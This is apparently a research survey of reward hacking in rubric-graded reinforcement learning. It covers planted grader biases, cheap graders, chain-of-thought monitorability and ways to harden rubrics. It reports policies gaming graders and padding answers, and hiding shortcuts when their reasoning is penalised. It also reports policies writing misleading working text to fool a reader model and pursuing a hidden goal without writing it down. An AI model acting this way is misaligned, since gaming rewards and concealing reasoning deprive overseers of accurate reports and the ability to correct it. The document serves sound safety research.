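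Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible on it, and a smaller Claude model graded the answer. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as well as a prepared honest one and went beyond a written list of what the evidence allows. Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them.

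On 45 especially hard tasks, the best writer's rubrics failed 36% of the time. Rubrics made directly from the lists of permitted claims never failed, which suggests that the tasks can be graded properly. But the final check used the same lists, so this isn't an independent test.

The failure rates depend heavily on which model checks for forbidden claims. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only that model, the rate ranged from 33% to 76%.

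Ordinary answers were much less of a threat than deliberate attacks. In a small test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric. On the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the top-scoring answer was always honest. On the other five, all the answers were dishonest, so any ranking would have put a dishonest one first. Training falls somewhere between these two tests. The policy never reads the rubric, but it learns indirectly what the rubric rewards from thousands of scores.

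### What carries over to graded reasoning

The grader errors should carry over best, because they concern how a model compares a criterion with a text on any subject. Of these, inferring unstated content seems the most dangerous in mathematics. A solution with a Miracle Step leaves out the step the grader needs to see, and the rubric may contain that step. A grader that fills it in will credit an argument the policy never made.

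Existing studies of proof grading show that some graders give flawed proofs too many points. In the test by Ospanov and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 scored the flawed proofs an average of 2.2 points out of 7 too high, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro scored them 1.4 points too high, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.7 points too low. No policy had trained against these graders, and one that did could be expected to learn which flaws a generous grader accepts.

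Polished writing may help flawed proofs pass. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs whose scores changed most when the grader received reference material. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a basic logical error. But their grader was also sometimes too strict, giving almost no marks to a correct proof because the model had first tried an approach that failed. A reward like that would discourage a policy from exploring and then correcting itself.

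In mathematics, a policy can also satisfy a criterion such as "obtains xy = 12" by writing the result without deriving it. The criterion needs to test the justification. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs its grader to credit an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. This is a good rule, but graders may not follow it reliably, since those in the medical and science runs often broke a clear rule about compound criteria.

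The damage from padding probably carries over less to mathematics. An overlong answer is a failure when a patient needs advice, but a long proof can be valid. Penalising every unnecessary sentence could even do harm, because the penalty might also fall on useful checks. Still, there are signs of the same incentive there. The policy trained with the Rubric Reward Model wrote longer solutions with more harmless slips, and the looping that Xie and colleagues observed may have a similar cause.

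Impossible tasks are rarer in mathematical training because developers usually choose problems with known answers. The nearest equivalent is a rubric that requires a false intermediate result because of a misunderstanding of the problem. Some of the rubrics Gemini wrote for Mang and colleagues may have this flaw. A policy can meet such a criterion by bluffing but not by giving a sound solution.

Researchers could directly measure how often graders wrongly give credit in mathematics by using graders that give a verdict on each criterion, such as those in AutoRubric and SRaR. A stronger panel of graders could recheck those verdicts at several points in training to give an exploitation rate for mathematical solutions. Checking a sample by hand would show how far to trust the panel.

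## What makes gaming start sooner or go further

It is hard to tell from an ordinary training run why a policy began to game its grader, because the grader has many weaknesses and nobody knows the true quality of every answer. Researchers can instead give the grader a single known weakness and watch whether and how the policy exploits it.

### Planting a bias in the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this with a training environment called CHERRL. Each answer earns

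$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the score from an ordinary rubric grader. A second grader checks the answer for one habit, such as self-praise, and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the habit and 0 otherwise. The bonus, $\alpha$, was 0.5 in the main runs. An answer that the ordinary grader scores at 0.4 therefore gets 0.9 if it has the habit, which beats a better answer that scores 0.7 without it.

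The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the total rises while the rubric score stalls or falls. "Unbiased" means only that nobody has added a bonus, and the rubric grader may still have flaws. On a sample that two of the researchers graded by hand, its scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

The researchers also use the separate scores to date the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which the average gap between the two rewards passes a threshold and the habit is common among the highest-scoring answers. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent result. But the gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers with the habit, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers have it. This onset therefore marks the spread of the habit, whether or not the answers get worse.

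The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The four habits were using certain words (lexical), closing warmly (tone), praising its own answer (self-praise) and following a fixed three-part structure (format). Six of the eight combinations of habit and training set led to hacking. The last column compares each hacked policy with one trained without a bonus, using HealthBench for the medical policies and a separate instruction-following benchmark for the others.

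| Setting | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Score compared with unbiased training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | −9.6 |
| VerInstruct, tone | None seen | – | – |
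| HealthBench, format | None seen | – | – |

Hacking started last in the two self-praise runs and did the most damage there. A run that shows no sign of hacking for 400 steps may still go badly wrong. The tone and lexical policies on HealthBench, by contrast, finished slightly above the untrained model.

### Habits that go with good answers

The researchers explain the differences in onset with an odds ratio, which measures how strongly a habit is associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking has begun. An answer counts as good if its unbiased score is above 0.5.

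$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the habit among good answers}}{\text{odds of the habit among other answers}}$$

Suppose 20% of good answers praise themselves and 32% of the others do. The odds of self-praise are then 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for good answers and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 for the others. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53, which is the value for self-praise on VerInstruct.

Training on quality also reinforces habits that tend to accompany good answers, making them common enough for the policy to encounter the bonus. When a habit tends to accompany bad answers, the lower rubric score counteracts the bonus. This might also explain why self-praise did so much damage, since a policy that adopts a habit typical of bad answers may pick up their other faults.

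The six runs broadly fit this account. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which would arise by chance about 6% of the time with so few runs. But most of the pattern comes from the difference between self-praise and the other habits, and the habit with the highest odds ratio was only the third to take hold.

The researchers also repeated two of the settings with smaller and larger bonuses. Their figures don't support the relationship in these runs, although they report that it held. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the lexical habit on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format habit on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), so it should have started later, but it started at step 133 and the format habit at step 316. The order was also wrong with $\alpha$ at 1.0.

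How often a habit appears at the start of training may matter more. The odds ratio doesn't account for this, yet training can't reinforce a habit that never occurs. The researchers suggest that two settings showed no hacking because the habits were rare. To separate the two explanations, they could teach the policy each habit until all were equally common, then start the biased training.

### How fast a habit spreads

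Most habits spread quickly once established. The lexical habit on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. But the format habit on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the bonus made almost no difference.

To find out why some weaknesses were exploited more slowly than others, the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each habit on request. It succeeded every time with the lexical habit, 99% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. They conclude that a policy exploits a weakness more slowly when the behaviour is hard to produce.

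This is plausible, but it rests on one case in which the habit spread slowly. A model that can produce the format two times out of three when asked could also go well beyond 30%. Difficulty may have slowed the spread, but the request test can't explain why the habit stayed so uncommon for so long.

### Finding the onset in training logs

In a real run, developers see only the total score. The researchers therefore built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a finished run, but not the separate parts of the reward. It compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that might be earning reward, counts how often it occurs, and searches for the step where the count starts to rise sharply.

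The best version's estimate was within seven steps of the reference onset on four of the six runs. It was 16 steps late on the lexical run with VerInstruct and 82 steps late on the format run. The format habit spread so gradually that the 12 pairs of thresholds gave onsets from step 301 to 443. The agent's estimate of 383 falls within that range.

Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps, compared with 120 for the detection agent using the same underlying model. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help. The detection agent probably did better because it could choose which steps to compare.

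Its explanations of the hacking were less reliable than its estimates of when the hacking began. One version identified the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within a step but wrongly attributed the hacking to a formatting template, so a developer who acted on that explanation would have fixed the wrong thing.

The researchers tested the agent only on the six hacked runs, so nobody knows how often it raises a false alarm. They had two unhacked runs that could have provided a first check.

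The planted habits are also unusually easy to find, because they leave a repeated phrase or layout. With Miracle Steps, the missing derivation is different in every problem, so to detect a rise, an agent would have to check the mathematics, which the training grader was already failing to do.

### How good does the grader have to be?

CHERRL's bonus is deliberately large, but developers using an ordinary grader want to know how accurate it must be before its mistakes stop mattering. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy exploited a weak grader far more than a strong one. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, also fell more than twice as much with the weak grader as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as much in science.

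In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 models as graders and used 12 of them to train policies on medical, legal and financial questions. A grader's agreement with three frontier models, which served as reference graders, didn't reliably predict how good the policy trained with it would be.

On the mixed set of HealthBench questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did. Its F1 score, which here measures how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets, was 0.81, against 0.71 for Grok. Yet training with GPT-OSS-20B raised the policy's score from 0.33 to only 0.37, while training with Grok raised it to 0.46.

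Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, as the grader scored on average within 1 point (on a 100-point scale) of the best policy in each comparison. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with Gemma costs about $0.45, compared with $133 for the researchers' reference grading with Claude Opus 4.6. But the researchers chose Gemma after seeing all the policies' results, which makes the result look better than it should. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy gave an average gap of 2.7 points from the best policy. On the mixed HealthBench questions, the gap was 6.2 points, and the policy gained less than half of the available improvement.

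| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training graders | One weak, one strong | Twelve, including cheap and expensive models |
| Policies | Qwen2.5, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Main measure | Share of new credits that the reference graders reject | Final policy's score from the reference graders |
| Length of training | At least 450 steps in medicine | About 100 steps on HealthBench, 50 on law and finance |

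These differences explain much of the disagreement. A policy can earn a lot of undeserved credit and still improve, so it can have both a high exploitation rate and a decent final score. The two studies are fairly close when compared on final scores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the weak-grader policy finished 3.9 points behind the strong-grader policy on HealthBench. That gap is larger than Plesner and colleagues' average gaps but smaller than their 6.2-point gap on the same benchmark.

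The stopping points matter too. The weak-grader policy's HealthBench score was still rising at step 100 and peaked at step 200, so a study that stopped at step 100 would have missed the decline. Four of CHERRL's six onsets also came after step 100. Steps aren't equal units across studies, because the learning rates and batches differ, but Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to longer training. They also didn't test for reward hacking. **Their evidence supports using cheap graders for short runs, and says little about how long those graders last.**

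### Why agreement is a poor guide

Researchers usually measure agreement on a fixed set of answers, before the policy has adapted to the grader. CHERRL shows why this can mislead. Suppose 1% of the untrained policy's answers have the habit that a biased grader favours. The biased grader would give the other 99% the same scores as an unbiased one, so it would look almost perfect in a screening test. Training would still make the habit more common, because the biased grader rewards it.

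Grading errors also differ in how much they affect learning. If a grader adds the same amount to every attempt's score, GRPO's advantages don't change, but if it gives extra credit to attempts with a certain feature, training reinforces that feature. An overall agreement rate counts both kinds of error equally.

A grader can be accurate and still give the policy too little to learn from. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small graders called probes, each a simple classifier that takes the internal state of an unchanged language model as input. Larger probes agreed slightly better with GPT-4o, whose verdicts they were trained on, but using the smaller 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the grader produced a much better policy.

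| Training grader | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave too many attempts nearly the same high score, which leaves GRPO few score differences to learn from. GPT-4o also scored the final policies, so the comparison wouldn't reveal any weakness the probes had inherited from GPT-4o.

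*QUBRIC* (2026) found little difference between policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter grader, a 235-billion-parameter one and a frontier model. It similarly attributes success to how reliably a grader applies the rubric and separates good answers from bad ones, rather than to the grader's general ability.

Graders also differ in how much they encourage a policy to write. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same policy with each of five graders, using identical rubrics. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 after it, so the gap between the highest and lowest final scores was about as large as the smallest gain from training.

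One of the five was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. On a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, the policy trained with it reached the limit on 97% of answers and scored below the untrained model. With a much higher limit, every trained policy beat the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar with this grader on financial questions, where the share of answers reaching the length limit rose from 9% to 96%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the references on 90% of the criteria there, but its policy scored 0.38, while most of the others scored about 0.45.

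Every policy that Plesner and colleagues trained on legal or financial questions grew much more verbose, so the long answers weren't unique to GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the extra text was useful.

### Where weak graders clearly fail

Neither study suggests that training works with any grader, however inaccurate. The weakest grader that Plesner and colleagues used for training, LFM2 24B, had an accuracy of only 52% on hard HealthBench questions. With this grader, the eight-billion-parameter policy still improved slightly, from 0.16 to 0.21, but the smallest policy fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one. A more capable policy may already answer well enough to avoid collapse for a while under a bad grader, though a single run at each size can't establish that.

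Qwen3-8B's failure as a grader was more surprising, because its F1 score on the hard questions was 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. The policy trained with Gemma scored 0.34, tied for the best result. When Qwen3-8B graded a policy that had started as a copy of itself, the policy's score fell to 0.08, half its score before training.

Self-grading may explain part of the decline, since a model may have the same blind spots when it grades as when it answers. But scores also fell for the two smaller policies trained with the same grader, from 0.15 to 0.09 and from 0.08 to 0.06, so something else about the grader's scores must have contributed. Plesner and colleagues couldn't identify it. All three policies declined despite the grader's fair agreement.

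### A small grader that never changes

The Rubric Reward Model (RRM) has four billion parameters, and its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Its small size isn't necessarily a problem, since the 1.7-billion-parameter probe shows that a small grader trained for the job can be more useful than a larger one without that training. The RRM also started from the same base model as its policy, but the Qwen3-8B results give no clear reason to think that this alone is dangerous.

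The grader's fixed weights are more worrying. Mang and colleagues list them as a limitation because a static grader might undervalue new but valid reasoning. It might also keep overvaluing the same bad reasoning. If the grader has a weakness, the policy has another chance to find it with every training step, and the weakness remains because the grader isn't updated.

If CHERRL's explanations are right, the policy should first exploit features that are easy to write and common in sound solutions, such as stating a plan or announcing a final check. A false derivation that can fool the grader is harder to produce, so it should spread more slowly. The RRM-trained policy did write longer solutions with more checking, but that could equally be a real improvement.

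Mang and colleagues don't report how much the policy exploited the RRM during its 200 steps of training, or what happens if training continues. Three of the six hacking onsets in CHERRL came after step 200. The RRM runs also used a tenth of Plesner and colleagues' learning rate, so each step may have changed the policy less and any hacking could take longer to appear.

In a longer run, the developer could easily check for one warning sign, a rubric score that keeps rising after accuracy has stopped improving, because the RRM's reward doesn't use the answer key. This check would miss a policy that learns to present lucky answers more convincingly, since its accuracy needn't change, so someone would have to read the solutions to catch it.

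## What grading the reasoning does to the reasoning

A grader can score only what the policy writes, so if the policy reaches an answer by a shortcut but writes down a more acceptable method, the grader scores that method. Training might therefore change how a policy describes its reasoning without changing how it reasons. The size of this risk depends on which text the grader reads.

### The solution and the working text

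For each problem, many recent reasoning models write a long chain of thought (CoT), in which they try ideas, make mistakes and change course. They then write a shorter solution for the reader. A trajectory includes both texts.

Developers want a model's solution to be correct and complete. The working text is useful mainly because a second model can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitoring as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Monitoring works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

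Rubric methods differ in which text they grade. Those for open questions mostly grade the solution, as Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues did with medical answers. *QED-Nano* likewise scores proofs. The Rubric Reward Model (RRM) grades the whole trajectory, while SRaR and *FaithMed* score individual reasoning steps. Some policies in these studies, such as those built on Qwen2.5, write their working and solution as a single text, so their developers can't grade one without the other.

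Grading only the solution doesn't leave the working text untouched. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a typical set-up, in which the reward depends only on the final output. For an attempt with advantage $A$, the training update is proportional to

$$A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and the sum covers every token $z_t$ of the working text as well as the output. Training therefore reinforces whatever working text came before a high-scoring output. But the policy gains nothing by making the working text look good, because the reward function never reads it.

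### How a penalty could teach concealment

Suppose a developer does let the grader read the working text, and has it deduct points for shortcuts. The argument that this will teach the policy to hide its shortcuts has five premises:

1. The policy sometimes takes a shortcut and mentions it in the working text.
2. The grader detects a shortcut more often when the text mentions it.
3. The policy can take the same shortcut without mentioning it.
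4. An undetected shortcut earns more reward than an honest attempt.
5. Training finds the silent shortcut at least as easily as it finds a better way to solve the problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest attempts at a hard problem produce the right answer 20% of the time and shortcuts produce it 60% of the time. A right answer earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.5 for each shortcut it detects. It detects 90% of the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning and 20% of the unmentioned ones.

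| Attempt | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The penalty makes an open shortcut score slightly lower than honest work, as the developer intended. But a silent shortcut still scores two and a half times as much as honest work. Honest work would score higher only if the grader detected more than 80% of silent shortcuts or the deduction exceeded 2 points. A deduction that large would heavily penalize honest work whenever the grader raised a false alarm.

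The first premise is clearly true of some models, such as the one that wrote "I've seen this" in its physics solution before giving the answer. The third premise is more doubtful. A model can recall an answer without saying so, but it may be unable to plan a complicated exploit without writing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), attributes a version of this reply to Korbak and colleagues (2025), who argued that complex problems often require a model to put its reasoning into words.

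### When graders read the working text

In an early demonstration of the problem, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought led it to conceal reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt cite four later papers in which similar pressure made working text less informative. They cite another that found the same effect when the reward for the working text conflicted with the reward for the output. The fourth premise describes this conflict.

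Google has since reported, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one of its training runs. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

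| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only what the model wrote would have concluded that it was hacking much less. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from only two runs.

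The 61% drop probably overstates the fall in the number of hacks the model admitted to. If hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and admitted ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer or less explicit words. So the penalty seems mainly to have added silent hacks and toned down the language, and a longer run might have strengthened both effects.

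OpenAI and Anthropic have both mistakenly exposed chains of thought to grading while training models that they then released. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function when training Claude Mythos, and the problem also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At OpenAI, some graders could read the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

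OpenAI found no clear damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, published by the safety research group Redwood Research in May 2026, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

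The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 per million trajectories overall, a policy mentions a goal its developers would find alarming, and the grader marks it down each time. Training could teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal without changing the general measure. Redwood Research considers this unlikely but thinks OpenAI's published evidence can't rule it out, partly because the scale of training is so large that even weak pressure might matter.

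These cases offer little reassurance about rubrics that grade the working text. The accidental graders saw a small share of the trajectories, and what they saw barely affected their scores. A rubric grader like the RRM reads every trajectory, and its score is meant to depend on the reasoning. **If such a rubric penalised shortcuts in a separate working text, the pressure to conceal them would be far greater than in the accidental cases.**

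Google gives its incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Both policies would still allow a rubric that grades only the solution.

### Silence without a penalty

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on tasks where the reward function, which received only the output, rewarded something other than what the prompt specified. For comparison, they trained copies of each model with a reward that matched the prompt.

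| Task | The prompt asks for | The reward pays for | Hack rate | Hack rate with a matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Judging | Preference scores for two answers that people liked equally | Favouring Gemini's answer over Claude's | 93–100% | 0% |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 11–15% |

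A monitor that read the working text flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, some models wrote up to three times the word limit, even though their working text had mostly been about staying within it.

Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the monitor could identify which reward a model had been trained on. They multiplied the share of wrongly rewarded attempts that it flagged by the share of correctly rewarded attempts that it left unflagged. The average was 0.17, lower than the 0.25 expected from flagging a random half of the attempts, mainly because the monitor flagged so few.

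In Google's comparison run, by contrast, the model kept mentioning its hacks when the grader couldn't see its reasoning. I think the results differ because the hacks began differently. Google's model already discussed most of its hacks at the start of the run, so training could either preserve or destroy that habit. Yan and Hewitt's models learned new habits from the reward. Writing too much requires no plan, and the prompt gave the models no reason to discuss it. If this is right, leaving the reasoning ungraded preserves admissions that a model already makes, but doesn't produce admissions about behaviour it learns later.

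This matters for rubrics even when they grade only the solution. The length task closely resembles the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in medical answers. A policy that learns to pad its answers to satisfy a rubric may produce reasoning about giving the patient clear advice, and a monitor that checks only that reasoning would find no sign of the padding.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the policy which behaviour seems to be rewarded. They show a language model attempts with high and low rewards and have it propose descriptions of what is being rewarded. They keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward and include it in the prompts during training. The policy then writes openly about the reward in its reasoning, in one case with the line "We need to produce buggy solution". Across the models and tasks where hacking occurred, monitorability improved by an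 average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The developer doesn't need to know about the flaw in advance. The method makes the hack easier to see, but the hack is still rewarded.

### How much a model can do without writing

The third premise of the concealment argument holds only if a model can do something useful without putting it into words. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by having 13 leading models answer questions without any working. They then inserted filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them.

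Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Some other models gained nothing, and the effect depended on the type of filler and the task. GPT-5.5 hardly needed filler, since it answered 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplications correctly without it. When it comes to concealment, I find those baseline scores more striking than the gains from filler, because a model that can multiply four-digit numbers without showing any working can also write working that has little to do with how it got the answer.

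The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 a second instruction, to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success at this from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the other multiplications. This shows that a model can pursue a second goal without revealing it in the text, but the goal was very easy. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model could decide from their last digits without multiplying. On two harder rules, filler gave no significant improvement.

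Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. The tasks were artificial, the gains were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning, and nobody tested whether filler could help a model evade a monitor in a realistic case. In one setting, filler helped even when the model couldn't use it to process the question, so something else must have caused that gain. Reinforcement learning also failed to make one open model benefit from filler at test time.

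Another of their experiments, closer to the problem with graders, rewarded a policy for right answers and deducted points if its working text helped a second model reach the same answer. The policy learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with spurious reasoning to a wrong conclusion. The second model followed the text to the end and was misled, while the policy used the cue word to go back to its first answer. The reward here directly favoured misleading text, which a rubric wouldn't be designed to do. But the experiment shows how readily a policy can learn to write its working text for the effect on a reader when its score depends on that effect.

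This gap between text and computation may widen. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could improve control over the writing. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

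### Why a derivation is harder to fake

Most of this evidence concerns what working text reveals about a model's intentions or behaviour. A rubric for a mathematical solution is usually used to check whether the derivation is valid, which depends only on what is on the page. A grader can't verify a statement such as "I will solve this without shortcuts" in the same way, because its truth depends on what the model does, which the grader can't see.

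A policy can conceal a shortcut by leaving it out of its written reasoning, but a good mathematical rubric penalises omissions. If a criterion requires a derivation of xy = 12, the policy gets credit only if it writes a derivation that is valid or looks valid to the grader. A valid derivation is what the developer wanted. One that only looks valid exploits the grader, but a stronger grader or a mathematician could still find the flaw in the text, whereas a shortcut that was never written down may leave no trace there.

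This is a strong reply to the concealment argument, but it covers only criteria about the content of the solution. Some rubrics also have criteria about how the model reached it. *FaithMed*, for example, gives credit for visible self-correction, but a policy can stage a correction and no reader could tell. Credit for visible rechecking in mathematics has the same weakness, and it may have contributed to the looping that Xie and colleagues observed.

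The reply also applies better to the solution than to the working text. Exploration consists largely of false starts, which don't belong in a proof. A grader that holds the working text to the standards of a proof would discourage a policy from trying ideas that might fail, or at least from writing them down.

When a model writes its working and its solution as separate texts, it is therefore safer to grade the solution strictly and leave the working out of the reward. Training then rewards the model for justifying its answer to the reader, but doesn't directly reward it for tidying up the record of how it found that answer.

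### Recalling the answer, then deriving it

A policy trained against Miracle Steps could keep recalling answers, as it may already do on problems it can answer correctly with no working, and learn to write a valid derivation afterwards. The solution would be sound, but the policy wouldn't have used the derivation to find the answer. Neither side of this argument fully covers that possibility. Baherwani and colleagues cite evidence that something like this already happens. In a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations long before a monitor could detect it in the working text.

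This hardly matters to someone who wants a proof. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it, and the proof is no worse for it. Knowing the answer also doesn't always save much work. In the functional equation whose only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, a policy that has memorized the pair can check it in one line by substitution. It still has to prove that no other pair works, which is harder, and having memorized the pair helps little with that. A rubric that requires the proof would still train a useful skill.

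Memorised answers matter more on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A policy that has memorised the root of a difficult equation can substitute it, show that there is only one root, and earn full marks without learning how to find roots. Its scores on familiar problems would then overstate how well it handles new ones. The developer can detect this by testing on newly written problems, without needing to know how the model reached its answers.

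A more serious problem would arise when the recalled answer is wrong. No valid derivation can lead to it, so a policy that has learned to write towards an answer it already has must make an error along the way. A rubric reward would discourage the errors the grader catches, so those that remain would tend to be ones it misses. I know of no direct evidence that rubric training has this effect. The human labels on the RRM-trained policy's solutions show no sign of it, but they cover only solutions with right answers. Annotators could check the policy's wrong answers for derivations that were steered towards a number the policy favoured from the start.

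It also matters which text the grader reads. Suppose a model's working text says "I remember that the answer is 73, so I need a proof", and its solution then gives a valid proof. A grader that reads only the solution would give it full marks, and the developer could still see from the working text that the model had recalled the answer. A grader that also read the working text and penalised the recall would reward the model for leaving that sentence out, even though doing so wouldn't improve the proof.

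## Making rubric rewards harder to game

Keeping the working text out of the reward reduces a policy's incentive to hide its shortcuts, but the policy can still game whatever text the grader scores. Even with a better grader, a policy can exploit what the rubric leaves out, as Mahmoud and colleagues showed. Researchers have therefore tried strengthening the rubric before training, varying it during training, and checking the grader.

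| Measure | Weakness it targets | Main cost | Tested on graded reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and repairing each rubric | Missing or vague criteria | Several rounds of model calls per question, before training | No |
| Adding criteria against known tricks | Phrases that fool the grader | Someone has to notice each trick first | No |
| Scoring a random subset of criteria | Shortcuts that earn the same credit at every step | Almost nothing | No |
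| Writing new criteria during training | Gaps that appear as the policy changes | Extra model calls at every step | Partly, since some questions were mathematical |
| Checking the grader's reasons | Faults that the grader invents or overlooks | Expert labels and a lot of computation | Yes, on proofs |

### Attacking the rubric first

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for gaps in a rubric before any policy trains on it. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model drafts a rubric for a question. An attacker then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and explains the answer's defect. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a quality judge, which never sees the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious.

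In one example, the question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia still gets full marks.

After a successful attack, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair.

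The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts. Rubrics refined with Zhang and colleagues' method, which compares strong answers, reached 74.0%.

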